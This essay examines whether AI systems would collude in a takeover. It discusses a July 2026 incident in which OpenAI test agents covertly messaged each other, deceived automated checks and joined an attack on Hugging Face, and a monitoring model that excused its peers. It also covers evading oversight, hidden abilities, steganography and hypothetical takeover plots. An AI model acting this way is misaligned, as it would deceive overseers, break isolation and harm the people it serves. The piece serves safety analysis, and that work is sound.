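Even a clear warning and a strong response may not stop a rogue AI. In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant describes an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*. An AI obviously went rogue, and the players agreed to unplug the servers worldwide. That took them a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players largely agreed that they had lost and that the AI would find a way to rebuild its power.

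## Would other AIs resist the leader or join it?

A rogue AI that survives on a few hidden computers needs help to rebuild its power. Other AIs might help it, or they might find it and turn it in. Copies of its own model are probably the easiest to win over. A model from another company may have quite different goals, and an AI that serves a rival government has orders to oppose it.

### When copies count as one AI

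In a footnote to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of powerful machinery as a single AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". By this definition, a million instances working toward the same end are parts of one AI. They suspect that whether to call them one AI or many is mostly a question of words, since AIs aren't evolved organisms with clear boundaries between individuals.

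The definition depends on what the copies want, and copies with identical weights can still want different outcomes. If an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, two copies of it want the same outcome, and neither cares which of them makes the paperclips. But if each copy wants a high score on its own test, one can succeed while the other fails. Developers often train a model by scoring each run on its own task, so real models could easily end up with this more selfish kind of goal.

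Copies of a model have ways of staying united that people lack. Whoever controls the model can retrain one copy and send the change to all the others. An AI in charge of the hundreds of millions of copies that Karnofsky imagined could use this method to correct any that drifted.

### The Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 showed how copies can behave when they discover each other. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each on its own task, to test whether they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to keep them apart, but some found a way to leave messages for the others. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Roughly 95% of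 the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, as the test's creators estimate that nobody could exploit 30 to 40% of its targets in the required way. The agents looked for a way to cheat, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if it found a shortcut. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. METR had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. By the AI's count, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

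OpenAI hadn't set up the scorer to run the check the agents feared, so the agents could have passed with a shortcut they found within hours of starting to talk.

The agents behaved neither like a single AI nor like a crowd of selfish ones. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but might teach the others something. One of them still had a lot of time left for its task and hesitated until it concluded in its reasoning that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another planned such an experiment but dropped it minutes before submitting its work, because it decided the risk to its own score was too great. METR saw very little explicit trading and no sign of free-riding.

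The agents also got in each other's way. They invented rules for pausing or vetoing work, but one agent announced a plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After another agent impersonated a peer by mistake, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically, which a single mind would not need to do.

Very few agents resisted. Of the 533 agents that had been reading and writing messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their job, while others saw no easy way to do it.

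Some copies in a conspiracy could still inform on the others. If no agent reports in $n$ independent trials, the highest plausible rate of reporting is about $3/n$, by a common statistical rule of thumb. For 1,300 transcripts that is 0.23%, or up to 2,300 informers among a million copies. But these trials weren't independent, because the agents were reading each other's messages. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task, then noted that its peers were doing it and continued.

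The incident provides little evidence about the agents' long-term goals. METR's investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how their training had produced this behaviour. The agents mostly aimed their deception at automated checks, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases.

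In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A commenter there offered a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. The motives METR recorded fit this explanation well.

But a rogue copy might not need the others to share its long-term goals, because it could just give them work. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found nine that had received assignments from one coordinating agent, sometimes through several others. That agent was trying to pass a test. If it had been trying to escape, some of its helpers might have done the same jobs without checking what they were for.

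### A model that checks its relatives

The incident also gave the investigators an unplanned trial of one AI watching another. The transcripts were far too long for people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits in six days.

METR found that Sol often took the side of the agents it was studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and gave it a harmless-looking description. Sol's account didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked another instance of Sol to review the case, and it suggested the first instance might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, since the other agents had approved it.

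METR didn't catch Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. Sol also made many ordinary mistakes, such as missing a lot of the data for a chart. Because the investigators relied only on Sol, they couldn't tell whether it was being lenient towards related models or just had poor judgement. Either would be a problem for a company that uses a model to guard copies of itself.

A different company's model might be stricter, but the July incident can't show whether it would be, because both models came from OpenAI. METR mentions reports that other companies' agents have set up similar message boards, but those reports don't show what agents from two companies would do if they met.

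### Leaving people out of the deal

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect differences between AIs to protect people. They think it is hard to predict whether one AI will dominate or several will share power. If there are several, they expect the AIs to respect each other's property but take everyone else's. Each AI would have to bargain with the others because they could hurt it, but it would have no such reason to bargain with people, who could do little to resist.

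They consider the objection that other AIs would see an AI that robs people as a thief and refuse to deal with it. They reply that nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his hens. People didn't respect the property of dodos either, and until fairly recently they often didn't respect that of people from other cultures.

At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, for example, European governments that had fought each other for centuries agreed on rules for claiming African territory. No African state took part. But the rivalry between these governments helped some of the people they wanted to rule. Ethiopia bought weapons from competing European powers and used them to defeat Italy at Adwa in 1896. Those powers had reason to deal with Ethiopia because it had money and an army, and because they wanted to weaken each other.

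People will be in a similar position for as long as they own the data centres and power stations. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a later time, when people have nothing the AIs need. Their argument is strong for that time, but the AIs have to reach it while people and other AIs are watching them.

### Conditions that make collusion fail

Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can keep AIs from colluding during this earlier period. His proposal appears in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the relevant section. It mainly concerns systems that answer questions. Several different AIs propose a plan, others compete to find faults in it, and people choose. An AI that proposes a harmful plan has to get it past every critic.

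Say five AIs check a piece of code, and each has a 30% chance of reporting a back door that the AI which wrote the code wants them to ignore. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 83\%.$$

If the checkers are copies that always make the same choice, the figure stays at 30%. Drexler therefore wants them to have different training, information and objectives.

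He lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. OpenAI's July test met few of them in practice.

| Drexler's condition | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many AIs have to take part | About 1,200 did, but a handful could start |
| One defector can spoil the plan | Agents that refused stayed out, and the rest continued |
| The AIs have different histories and objectives | About 95% ran on one model, and all or nearly all had the same kind of task |
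| They can communicate only through a few limited channels | OpenAI meant to isolate them, but they found a way to talk |
| Each makes a single decision and sees little of what others do | Many ran for days and read each other's results |
| They don't know that they share a situation | Newcomers learned this from the messages |

The incident is therefore a poor test of Drexler's proposal, but it casts doubt on his expectation that developers will adopt these conditions because they are practical. Running thousands of copies of one good model is cheaper than training many different ones, and customers want agents that can work for days and remember what they have done.

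Limits on communication may not hold either. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* cites 2024 research on steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Two AIs that could do this might discuss a plot in a report that their supervisors had read and approved.

A more general objection is that very intelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate, however cleverly people had arranged their incentives, because they would all gain from it. That may be true of superintelligences, but it is less convincing for the AIs that would have to guard against the first takeover attempt. Those AIs might be good at finding bugs but bad at judging whom to trust, and they would all need that judgment if any one of them could ruin the plot by revealing it.

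### Joining on a promise

A rival AI that discovers the leader's plan has to compare what it would get from each side. Suppose its owners will let it have 5% of what it could want, and the leader offers it 20% for its help. If it stays loyal to its owners and the leader wins anyway, it gets nothing. The table gives the value of each choice as a share of a complete victory.

| Leader's chance of winning alone | Leader's chance with help | Staying loyal | Joining, if the leader will surely pay | Joining, if there is a 50% chance it will pay |
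|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 4.5% | 8% | 4% |
| 60% | 70% | 2% | 14% | 7% |

A leader has to be trustworthy to attract allies when it is weak, but when it is strong it can attract them with a doubtful promise, because they expect it to win without their help. In this example, other AIs are most likely to resist if they discover the leader's plan early, which is also when the leader is most careful to hide it.

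The leader's promise to other AIs is hard to enforce, because no court or army could make it keep its word once it rules the world. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs could inspect each other's minds for honesty, or redesign themselves so that others can verify it. They could also merge, or jointly supervise the creation of a new AI that represents them all, as three AIs do with Consensus-1 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. People couldn't join such a deal safely, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

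*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal form of cooperation, in which AIs read each other's code and adopt a single set of goals that gives each as much control as it could expect to win by fighting. The post gives two reasons to doubt that it would work quite this way. An AI's values may not be written down as an explicit goal, and another AI can't be sure that the code it is reading is the code that is running.

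With today's methods, an AI could show another its weights and still reveal little about what it wants. Sable needs three years to understand its own mind well enough to build a successor it trusts. If it had met an equal during those years, it couldn't have proved its honesty by sharing its weights, and the two couldn't have built a joint successor that both knew was loyal. The AIs in these stories may therefore have to trust each other before they have the technology to verify each other's goals.

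*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs might not even need to talk to each other to join forces. Suppose two superintelligences are kept apart by their supervisors, but each knows that both would gain from a joint plot and that the other reasons in much the same way. If one decides to cooperate and share the gains honestly, it can expect the other to have decided the same.

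Coordination without communication is most plausible between copies of the same AI. In July 2026, agents set up two message boards within about five hours, and the founder of the second didn't know about the first. The agents also often understood very cryptic messages immediately. METR thought this might be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Yet even these agents started communicating as soon as they could. To coordinate without communicating, two models with different training would have to predict each other much better than either has probably had a chance to learn.

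AIs that want a deal can still fail to agree on one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Two people would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Suppose a shared concert is worth 2 to the person who prefers the composer and 1 to the other, and going alone is worth 0. If they have to choose without talking and neither is known to give way, the usual solution is for each to pick their own favourite two times in three. They then go to different concerts five times out of nine.

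Two AIs dividing the universe could disagree about whether to split it equally, by computing power, or by each side's chance of winning a war. Each rule sounds fair to the AI it favours. The AIs would also have to agree on when to attack, and a mistake about the timing could expose them both.

### Would people do better under several AIs?

If AIs take power, people might still prefer several rulers to one. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) assumes that super-AIs are already in power and examines competition between them. The usual argument for competition is that no single AI's mistake or cruelty would affect everyone, and that people could play one ruler off against another.

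The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that under surprisingly weak conditions, even a greedy, misaligned superintelligence would not take everything. He draws on three ideas from the economics of human rulers. People can leave a ruler who takes too much and move to one who takes less. A ruler who lives off a country's output wants that output to grow. And someone who trades on credit can promise goods that don't exist yet, which a robber can't seize.

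A toy example, with numbers that aren't Thompson's, shows how the ruler's interest in output can protect people. Let people produce $1 - t$ when a ruler takes a share $t$ of what they make, because heavier taxes discourage work. The ruler's income is

$$t(1-t),$$

which is highest at $t = 0.5$, when it equals a quarter of what untaxed people would produce. Taking everything would leave the ruler with nothing.

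This protection lasts only while the ruler has no better use for the land and energy that people need. The ruler could keep all of a robot's output, so it would gain from replacing people once robots were just over a quarter as productive as untaxed people. Competition for subjects makes the people who stay better off but lowers this threshold. If the ruler can take only 10% before its subjects leave for another country, its income from them falls to 9% of what untaxed people would produce, and robots that produce slightly more than that would be worth more to it. Rulers who compete for land instead of subjects give the subjects no protection.

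Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) propose that people and AIs start trading earlier, while people still have plenty to offer. They would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims, so that AIs and people can make many small deals that benefit both. They argue that this would change the best strategy for each side and make peace more stable.

Such rights could also affect whether an AI joins the leader. A model with property would have something to lose if a takeover attempt failed, and perhaps also if it succeeded, since the winner might not honour human contracts. In the earlier example, if the leader had a 10% chance of winning alone, raising the loyal share from 5% to 10% would make loyalty worth 9%, slightly more than even a fully trustworthy offer from the leader. The rights would have less effect if the leader were already strong. They would also give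 a hidden AI a legal way to earn money and rent computers.

### Sabotage between states

An AI that is truly loyal to its government won't join another country's leading AI for a share of the universe, at least without its government's consent, and will instead help its government stop the leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) claims that governments would try to stop the leader anyway, by sabotaging any rival state's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI. It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

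Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to sabotage the leading state's AI project whether or not that state can control its AI, since they are in danger either way. A rival could start with secret operations that spoil training runs and go as far as destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are easy enough that the superpowers already face this threat from each other.

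They also explain why a rival might not wait. Some AI-built weapons could undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by revealing where every nuclear submarine was hiding. A state that expected to lose its deterrent this way would have to act while it still had it. Other weapons, such as a cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure, would leave deterrence intact.

How far a government would go to stop the project depends on the risk of war. Suppose the government thinks that domination and war would be equally bad, and that any attack on the project would succeed. A covert cyberattack with a 2% chance of starting a war makes sense once the project has more than a 2% chance of achieving dominance. If the only option left were a missile strike with a 30% chance of starting a war, attacking would make sense only if the project's chance of dominance were above 30%.

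The government has to estimate these chances from outside, which is much harder than detecting a missile launch. A company can make its training far more efficient without changing how its building looks from a satellite. The government might also act too late if the takeoff lasted only weeks, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Even a successful attack would only delay the leader, unless it also destroyed every copy of the weights and scattered the people who knew how to train another model.

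Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such a standoff could need careful management to stay stable. They want states to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let others see some of what happens inside them. These measures would make mistakes rarer and attacks less deadly. Openness would help most, though a state that was winning would have little reason to offer it. It is hard to check whether the standoff already exists, because governments hide successful sabotage and successful deterrence produces no visible event.

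### An AI that nobody suspects

Rival governments could attack an AI without knowing it was hostile. They would react to its abilities, so they might sabotage Galvanic's 200,000-GPU run even if they believed Sable was perfectly obedient. Reacting to abilities has an advantage over testing for bad intentions, because an AI that hides its hostility can pass those tests by behaving well.

But a hidden AI can conceal its abilities too. Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis but chooses not to, so a foreign intelligence agency would see only a good new model and a few modest results. In the example above, the agency's estimate might never reach 2%. Once the AI had copies on machines in many countries, destroying its developer's data centre would no longer stop it, and might kill the people best able to recognise it.

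The threat would give a hidden AI another reason to escape or attack early. The AI's government can't deter it the way it deters a foreign president, because nobody knows there is anyone to threaten.

A standoff based on sabotage could even help such an AI. Clymer's U3 fabricates intelligence reports to start a war, and it would have to fabricate much less to persuade a nervous government that a foreign laboratory was close to dominance. The government would then destroy the AI's most dangerous competitor and believe it had defended itself. To prevent this, the government would need a second source of advice that the AI couldn't influence, such as a differently trained model running on separate machines.

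## What can a takeover story show about the risk?

Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable starts a pandemic, and Clymer's U3 uses false intelligence reports to start a war. Clymer didn't offer his story as a forecast, and Yudkowsky and Soares say Sable follows one of many routes to the same end. Readers still have to decide how much such stories should change their estimate of the danger.

On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They expect the real future to be full of odd details that would make a story hard to believe. Most people in 1925 had never driven a car or seen a refrigerator, so anyone telling them about social media and obesity would have had to explain much of the modern world first. Yudkowsky and Soares left such details out, which makes the story easier to follow. But a plot that seems believable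 because its writers removed the odd parts is poor evidence that anything like it will happen.

### What each added step costs

A plot comes true only if every step in it happens. With five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole is

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%.$$

A sixth step of the same kind lowers it to 26%. Readers tend to find a story more likely as it gains details, because details make it vivid. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked others how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension was. The second group gave higher probabilities, although the suspension alone can't be less likely than the suspension plus an invasion.

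A philosophy blogger called Bentham's Bulldog used the step-by-step method in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He listed five things that might prevent a catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Max Harms, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes his figures in a reply.

| What might prevent a catastrophe | Chance that it does | Chance of catastrophe still left |
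|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds an AI that could take over | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes it safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods make it safe | 70% | 8% |
| People catch it misbehaving and shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| It can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Harms answers that this is an example of the "multiple stage fallacy", a name Yudkowsky coined about ten years earlier. Someone who splits an event into enough stages and picks a moderate probability for each can make almost anything look unlikely. The same method can also make an event look likely. Harms points out that if people have a 99% chance of surviving AI in each year they reach, they have a 63% chance of dying from it within a century.

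Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and thought he had avoided it, because each of his estimates assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. It is hard to account fully for what those failures would imply. If ordinary training doesn't make an AI safe, one likely reason is that alignment is harder than he thought, which would also make better methods less likely to work. Cutting his estimate of the chance that those methods work from 70% to 30% raises his total risk from 2.6% to 6%.

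Even the lower number isn't reassuring, since Bentham's Bulldog himself thinks a misaligned AI is more likely to kill his readers than a car accident is. Some people chain assumptions together until the danger looks a century away, but on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thinks it is hard to do this without leaving at least a 5 to 10% chance of disaster in the next decade. The objection from detail is strong against Sable's plot but much weaker against the general worry behind it.

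### Ten ways to lose

Harms also complains that the five stages omit other ways to reach the same result. Someone might use an obedient AI to make a biological weapon, or AIs might gradually outcompete people without ever attacking them. When any one of several routes is enough, adding routes raises the total. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

People tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of many will, according to a passage by Kahneman that Farnam Street quotes. A reader of a single takeover story may therefore overestimate how likely its plot is and still underestimate the overall danger.

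Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on there being many routes to a dangerous AI. Their website suggests that a breakthrough in long-term memory might produce one, or that progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Soares made the general claim earlier in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (So8res, 2022). He thinks most possible outcomes are ruinous and that people have to steer a narrow course to avoid them. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

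The total depends on the accuracy of the estimates that go into it. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite of the error Harms complains about: a writer lists many routes, slightly overrates each, and gets a very large total. If the ten routes had a 3% chance each, the total would be 26%, not 65%. The post adds that people rarely calculate the total. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that it has many routes, and leave the reader to imagine a large number.

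### One condition behind every route

The more serious weakness is that the routes may not be independent. If a pandemic, a war and a swarm of tiny machines each work only for an AI far ahead of its rivals, all three routes fail when no AI gets that far ahead.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that one system gets far enough ahead, and each of the ten routes has a 10% chance of working if it does. The total is then

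$$0.3 \times 0.65 \approx 20\%.$$

A writer might reply that the 10% was each route's overall chance of working and already included the chance of a lead. In that case, each route must work a third of the time when there is a leader, and the total rises to 29%. Adding more routes can never raise it above 30%.

The same problem affects a list of AI advantages, such as speed and mathematical ability, in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). The paper argues that any one of them could let an AI capable of scientific work quickly outperform humans. That makes it more likely that some AI will surpass people, but it does little to show that only one will, because a rival's AI would also think fast and be good at mathematics.

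Some routes to disaster don't require a leader. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller disruptions interact until civilization can't recover. The 30% limit doesn't apply to that route, or to the weaker, early attacks that Sotala described.

### A group in place of a leader

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the 30% limit because they think a group of AIs could do what a single leader does. Their website sketches a leaderless version of the story that relies on such a group.

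How far this raises the total depends on how likely the AIs are to act together. Call that chance $g$, and suppose a united group has the same ten routes as a leader. The total becomes

$$0.65 \times (0.3 + 0.7g).$$

The total returns to 65% only if the AIs are certain to unite. Suppose the plan needs five separately trained AIs, each with an 80% chance of joining. If they decide independently, $g$ is 33% and the total is about 34%. The objection from detail applies again here, because all five must agree. If the five share the same faults and always decide alike, $g$ is 80% and the total is 56%.

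The answer therefore has to assume that separately built AIs tend to fail in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares think so because nobody would know how to steer any of them properly. Kraus replies that alignment might be easier than they think, and that it might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. The answer also has to assume that the AIs find and trust one another before any of them warns people, and that any that stay loyal are too weak to stop the rest.

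Yudkowsky and Soares compare such AIs to captive dragons, which they say would be just as dangerous if they grew up slowly. Once mature, the dragons "look at each other and nod" and then roast their keepers. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. For the question of rivals, the doubtful part is the nod, which requires each dragon to know what the others want and none to prefer the keepers' side.

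### Can anyone test the stories?

Barnett and his co-authors founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They mainly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer parables and a long story about Sable in place of evidence. They want a theory that makes predictions about today's AIs, and don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They think the theory's most natural prediction, that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, has failed.

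Yudkowsky and Soares say friendly behaviour proves little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be trying to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

A commenter, S.K., gave a detailed answer in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. argues that no existing AI could survive without people or take over the world, so an AI that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. In a discussion of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader added that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, which leaves only logical arguments to go on before then.

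These replies explain why an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, but they don't provide evidence of danger. The cookie comparison also has a gap, because people trust their colleagues after long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned them and didn't, and nobody has that kind of experience with an AI that could have taken over the world.

The single steps in a takeover story are easier to test than its ending. The Hugging Face incident happened less than eight months after Barnett and colleagues published their essay, and it makes it much harder to dismiss the part of the book in which Sable's instances find each other and work together. But OpenAI's agents were mostly trying to pass a test. That is close to reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Barnett and colleagues had already counted reward hacking among the most plausible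 future risks.

They also expect AIs to pass through a long middle period in which they are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can easily switch off but can't conquer the world. People could then notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Such a period would also test the stories, because AIs strong enough to attempt a takeover but too weak to succeed would leave evidence of their goals.

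### Too many twists

Alexander's complaint is partly literary. He finds the Sable story "unnecessarily dramatic" and wants fiction about superintelligence to feel like *The Martian*, in which everything seems normal for the technology involved, rather than *Star Wars*. He prefers *AI 2027*, which he helped with. In it, an AI becomes misaligned during development, its company releases it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people hand it the economy because that makes money. The Sable story includes a 16-hour test, stolen cryptocurrency, devoted human boyfriends and girlfriends, and a plague, and each twist could make a reader stop believing it.

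Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from about 2005, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. Sable, the AI in their story, has to gain power through hacking and disease, whereas Alexander expects people to hand it over. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that Sable has many options and that they picked its route arbitrarily. A story in which people hand over power also usually takes longer, which gives another laboratory more time to catch up.

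Kraus criticises the story for what it takes for granted. He thinks the case for doom depends on three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. To argue that the AI would win, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus answers that billions of highly competent AI agents might already be at work when the first superintelligence appears, so its opponents might have modern weapons too. On the period before superhuman AI, they say humanity responds badly to shocks, a claim he thinks would take a book of its own to assess. He doesn't think the sceptics have won the argument either, since even a small chance of extinction may be too high.

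### What a story is good for

Gaps are easier to notice in a story than in a general argument, because the writer has to say what happens next. In Tegmark's story, for instance, no rival ever appears. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists evidence for various parts of Sable's story, including resistance to shutdown, awareness of being in a test, and a large jump in ability from a single run. It lists none for the sabotage of rival companies or for how other AIs would respond, so those parts of the plot have the least support.

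A story can also show which assumption its ending depends on. S.K. uses *AI 2027* to answer the claim that companies can fix problems as they appear. In the story, OpenBrain improves its AI version by version but misses Agent-3's misalignment because researchers can't read the model's reasoning. A fictional company can't prove that this approach will fail. But S.K. also quotes *AI 2027* as admitting that if such AIs still reasoned in mostly honest English, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be more optimistic. Developers can check whether each new model reasons that way.

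Kraus treats the obstacles Sable overcomes as points where people could have stopped it. Readers can do the same with other stories to get an idea of what to watch for.

| Event in a story | What somebody might notice early |
|---|---|
| Sable begins to think in a form its monitors can't interpret | Reasoning that becomes unreadable during a long run |
| Clippy copies itself out of MoogleBook | Terabytes leaving the company at night |
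| U3 stops guarding its own weights | Security that weakens after an AI takes charge of it |
| Sable corrupts other companies' training runs | An unusual number of failures across the industry |

No single company could see the last of these, but companies that told each other about their failures could. If one training run in ten normally fails and ten companies each start a run, the chance that at least five fail by accident is about 1 in 600. But competitors usually keep their failures secret. Sable's campaign depends on that secrecy, an assumption the book never states.

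A single story is a poor guide to policy, however. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing a strategy against several plausible futures, and Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) explains that a measure that helps in one scenario may do harm in another. Restricting advanced models to governments and trusted companies makes some dangers less likely but also concentrates power. A rule that allowed only one closely guarded laboratory to train such models would have made U3 harder to steal, but it would also have removed most of Sable's need for sabotage.
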